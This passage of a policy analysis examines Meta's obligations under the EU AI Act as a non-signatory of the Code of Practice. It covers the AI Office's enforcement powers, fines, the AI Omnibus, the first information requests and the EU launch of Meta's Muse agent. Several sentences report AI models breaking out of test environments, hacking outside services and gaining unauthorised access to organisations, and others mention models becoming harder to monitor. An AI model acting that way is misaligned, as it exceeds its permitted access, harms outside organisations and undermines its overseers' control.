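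Outside the Code, Meta is bound only by the Act. It can switch to a better testing method without checking whether a commitment allows it, which is valuable for a company that expects its methods to change quickly. If Meta disagrees with the AI Office, the dispute is about the law, and the Court of Justice can settle it.

But the Act is much vaguer than the Code. The Code's two-day deadline may be inconvenient, but a company knows when it has missed it. It is harder to know when a delay counts as "undue delay" under the Act. The Act's term "adequate" is vaguer still, and Meta may not find out whether the Commission considers its methods adequate until long after it has released a model. Signing would at least have given Meta what Virkkunen called "a clear, collaborative route to compliance" (quoted in Andrews).

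Meta still faces the Code's ambiguities as a non-signatory. If it follows the suggestion to carry out a gap analysis, which compares its own measures with the Code's, it has to interpret the same text as the signatories do and also defend every difference. The Commission can also approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give the code "general validity" across the EU. The guidelines do not explain what that would mean for a company that has not signed.

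Kaplan's argument is therefore weak as a claim about legal certainty, and it has become weaker since the Commission and the Board accepted the Code. Meta has more freedom outside the Code but less assurance that its choices are lawful. It could regain some of that assurance by following the Code wherever it has no objection and explaining the exceptions. Its gap analysis would then be short, and the AI Office could assess most of what Meta does against a familiar standard. Meta would still not get the lighter supervision and possible reduction in fines that come with signing.

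## What can the AI Office do since August 2026, and what has it done about Meta?

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from Meta, test its models, require changes to them, have them taken off the EU market and fine the company. So far it has publicly used only the first of these powers, sending formal requests for information to dozens of companies in August. No public record confirms that Meta was one of them.

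### Which Meta models do the rules cover, and from when?

The duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that day. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, recalls the supervision between those dates as very cooperative. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

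| Meta model | Release | When Meta must comply in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | By 2 August 2027, if it was on the EU market before August 2025 |
| Muse Spark, Muse Spark 1.1 | April and July 2026 | From EU release |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | From EU release |
| Muse Wonder, Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | From EU release |

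Llama 4 is a difficult case because Meta's use policy withholds the licence from people and companies based in the EU, though they may still use products that run on the model. Under the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles), a company that builds its own model into its own product has placed the model on the market. Meta could therefore have placed Llama 4 on the EU market through Meta AI, the assistant it launched there in March 2025. If it did so before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply; otherwise the duties applied at once.

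The Muse models came too late for the longer deadline, but it is less clear when each of them reached the EU. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 with a paid tier for developers (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1*) and put the weights of Muse Spark Open online in October. The Commission's guidelines count both API access and a public download as placing a model on the market. But a US release does not show that a model reached the EU, since Meta can exclude European users, as it did in Llama 4's licence. The clearest date is 7 December 2026, when Meta launched its Muse agent in the EU, along with whichever model runs it.

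### The powers, from a letter to a fine

Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act set out the AI Office's powers. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers apply to companies whether or not they signed the Code, and wherever they are based.

**Requests for information (Article 91).** The Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires and for anything else it needs to check compliance. It must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent.

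The Commission's requests are the first formal questions a company outside the Code faces about how it says it complies. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not responding, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

**Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but it must consult the AI Board first. It can do this when the provider's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

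Anyone, including the AI Office, can download and test Muse Spark Open, but the Office would need Meta's cooperation to examine Muse Wonder. Even for Muse Spark Open, the weights alone would not show how Meta trained the model or what it did about the risks.

**Measures and market restriction (Article 93).** The Commission can require a provider to comply with its Article 53 duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can also require the provider to reduce that risk. These are all "requests" under the Act, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. If a provider offers commitments on systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

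Withdrawal would work well against a model that Meta runs on its own servers but badly against Muse Spark Open, because Meta cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, fails to answer a request, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a required measure. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

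Meta's 2025 revenue was about $201 billion, so its maximum fine in 2026 is about $6 billion, or €5.3 billion at the average 2025 exchange rate. The €15 million figure only matters for companies with revenue below €500 million. A fine imposed in 2027 would be based on Meta's 2026 revenue.

The 7 percent maximum fine that the press sometimes cites, which would be about $14 billion for Meta, is for prohibited AI practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It does not apply to a provider that fails to document a general-purpose model or assess its risks.

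Six billion dollars is the maximum fine, and any actual fine could be lower. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and it must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What did the AI Omnibus change for Meta?

The EU adopted the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 8 July 2026, less than a month before enforcement began. It gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems. For example, some organisations that use these systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights. That duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, and Uuk gives 2 December 2027 as the new date. The Omnibus did not delay the powers over general-purpose models.

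It also widened the AI Office's remit over Meta. The Office had mostly dealt with models, the underlying technology, while national authorities were to supervise most AI systems, the products that people use. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission now has exclusive responsibility for systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company. It also has exclusive responsibility for systems that are part of the very large platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, which include Facebook and Instagram.

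Most of Meta's AI products probably belong to at least one of these groups. An assistant that runs on a Muse model is in the first, and an AI feature inside Instagram is in the second even if another company made the model. The AI Office in Brussels, rather than a different authority in each member state, therefore supervises both Meta's models and these products under the AI Act.

The Omnibus gave the Commission separate powers over these systems in new Articles 75a to 75d. They cover inspections, binding commitments, fines and periodic penalties. Rijo's publication has described the periodic penalties as a 5 percent daily penalty. Article 101, which covers models, has no daily penalties.

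This expansion means that Meta deals with the AI Office on more subjects than it did when Kaplan announced the refusal. The expansion is unrelated to the Code, and Meta's products would be under the same supervision if the company had signed, as Google's are.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler notes that the requests, titled "Simple request for information", were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

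Henna Virkkunen described the subjects to Euractiv two days later. The Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither humans nor an AI could steal a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these developers had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had already reported that many companies' summaries contained little information and that some companies had published none.

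Virkkunen would not name the recipients, but said they included some developers of "the most advanced" models. She said the Commission had not asked every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some for months. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

Neither Meta nor the Commission has confirmed that Meta received a request. Meta's silence shows little, since four signatories of the Code were just as silent. Meta is an obvious candidate for the safety questions because of the capabilities it claims for its models. It would also have been a candidate for the copyright questions if it had not published its training summary or had left informal questions unanswered, but there is no public information on whether either was the case.

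Two recipients became public in October, when Virkkunen talked about the requests at a summit in Dublin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests followed a series of incidents in the summer, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office thought the documents the two companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

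It is not entirely clear whether these requests were new. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October. But the subjects Virkkunen listed in Dublin (security, external evaluation and monitoring) were almost the same as in August, so she may have been talking about the August letters.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

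Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### Has Meta faced more scrutiny than the signatories?

The only companies publicly known to have received requests so far, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the whole Code, and they may also face the first formal investigations. This looks like the opposite of the Commission's 2025 warning that companies outside the Code might face more scrutiny.

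But this is weak evidence against the prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted attention because their models hacked other organisations, and signing the Code would not protect them from questions about that. The names of the other recipients are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office has sent Meta more questions than Google.

The Commission sent formal copyright requests to more than 30 companies, while the Code had 21 full signatories in September 2026. Even if every full signatory received a request, around ten of the recipients had not signed the full Code. The real number is probably higher, since it is unlikely that every signatory had failed to publish a summary or answer informal questions. This does not show that the other companies received requests because they had not signed.

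Virkkunen's explanation suggests that the criterion was instead how much the AI Office already knew about a company. Signatories have an advantage because they already send the Office the documents that the Code prescribes. But a company that hasn't signed can also keep in close contact with the Office, and Meta may have done so. Her remark could therefore fit equally well whether or not Meta received a request.

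Mätzler's account of what the AI Office expects is a better indication of how it treats non-signatories. By August, providers should have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative in the EU, and either signed the Code or arranged to comply with "its three chapters another way". But the Act only requires a company like Meta to satisfy Articles 53 and 55, not the Code's chapters.

This is a lawyer's impression, not the Commission's wording, and Mätzler may have been summarising loosely. If it is accurate, the AI Office has begun to use the Code as its checklist for everyone, which would support Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act.

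### What limits the AI Office?

The AI Office's first limit is staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It has to cover every general-purpose model in the EU, including several from Meta in 2026 alone. Letters take less work than evaluations, which helps to explain why the Office started with letters and why it has to choose its targets.

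Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. A whistleblower could be especially useful in Meta's case, because Meta doesn't send the Office the reports that the Code would require.

The law may also limit what the AI Office can do, because the Act exempts research activities and the summer's incidents happened during testing. In September, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend in such cases. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

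The Commission can point to Article 55, which explicitly covers systemic risks that come from developing a model. The companies can answer that the article binds only providers of models on the market, and that a model in testing may never reach the market.

The outcome matters directly to Meta because its Muse Spark 1.1 also hacked an outside service during testing. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies. If the Commission establishes that it can act on such incidents, it could ask Meta the same questions it asked OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public sign that it has done so.

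The procedural rules are less settled for Meta's products than for its models. On 12 October 2026 the Commission published a draft regulation on how it will conduct cases under the new Articles 75c and 75d. The draft names no company. It covers only AI systems, so it would apply to a case about an assistant in Instagram but not to one about the training summary for a Muse model.

Under the draft, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Rijo explains that any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would let a small office open a case without having to finish it quickly, but Meta could face questions about a product long after replacing it. A company could see the evidence against it only through outside advisers, which would protect other companies' business secrets but make it harder for the company's own engineers to help with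 the defence.

The consultation on the draft closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### The Muse agent comes to the EU

Meta's most significant AI release in the EU since enforcement began is an agent, also called Muse, that carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. Meta first launched it in September 2026 to book, buy and negotiate on a user's behalf (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). It was available in the United States and Britain before Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December.

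Adults in the EU can use Muse in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. It can connect to a user's email, calendar and Instagram account, and keeps working on longer tasks when the app is closed. Users choose what it may read in a connected account, and it is supposed to ask them before it sends an email or buys something. A separate setting controls whether Meta can use their conversations to improve its models, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026).

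The Commission confirmed on 30 November that Meta had told it about the launch in advance, Κωστάκη (2026) reported for the Cyprus News Agency in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*. Schock (2026) adds in *Meta Muse* that the Commission did not approve the launch. It did not have to, because the Act has no general approval procedure for AI models or for products like this one. The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the systemic-risk threshold, but it is not known whether Meta's message was related to that duty.

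The Commission said on the same day that it was ready to accept commitments from Meta in an investigation under the Digital Services Act. That case is separate from the AI Act, as is the antitrust investigation the Commission opened in December 2025 into Meta's treatment of rival AI assistants on WhatsApp. Neither is evidence of how Meta complies with its duties as a model provider.

If Muse runs on one of Meta's own models, as its name suggests, the AI Office supervises both the agent and the model. For the agent, the main rules in force are the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. If the model carries systemic risk, Meta also has to assess the risks of using it in a product that can read people's email and spend their money. These risks are different from those of a chatbot. When Muse launched, the Commission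 had not announced any inquiry into it under the AI Act.
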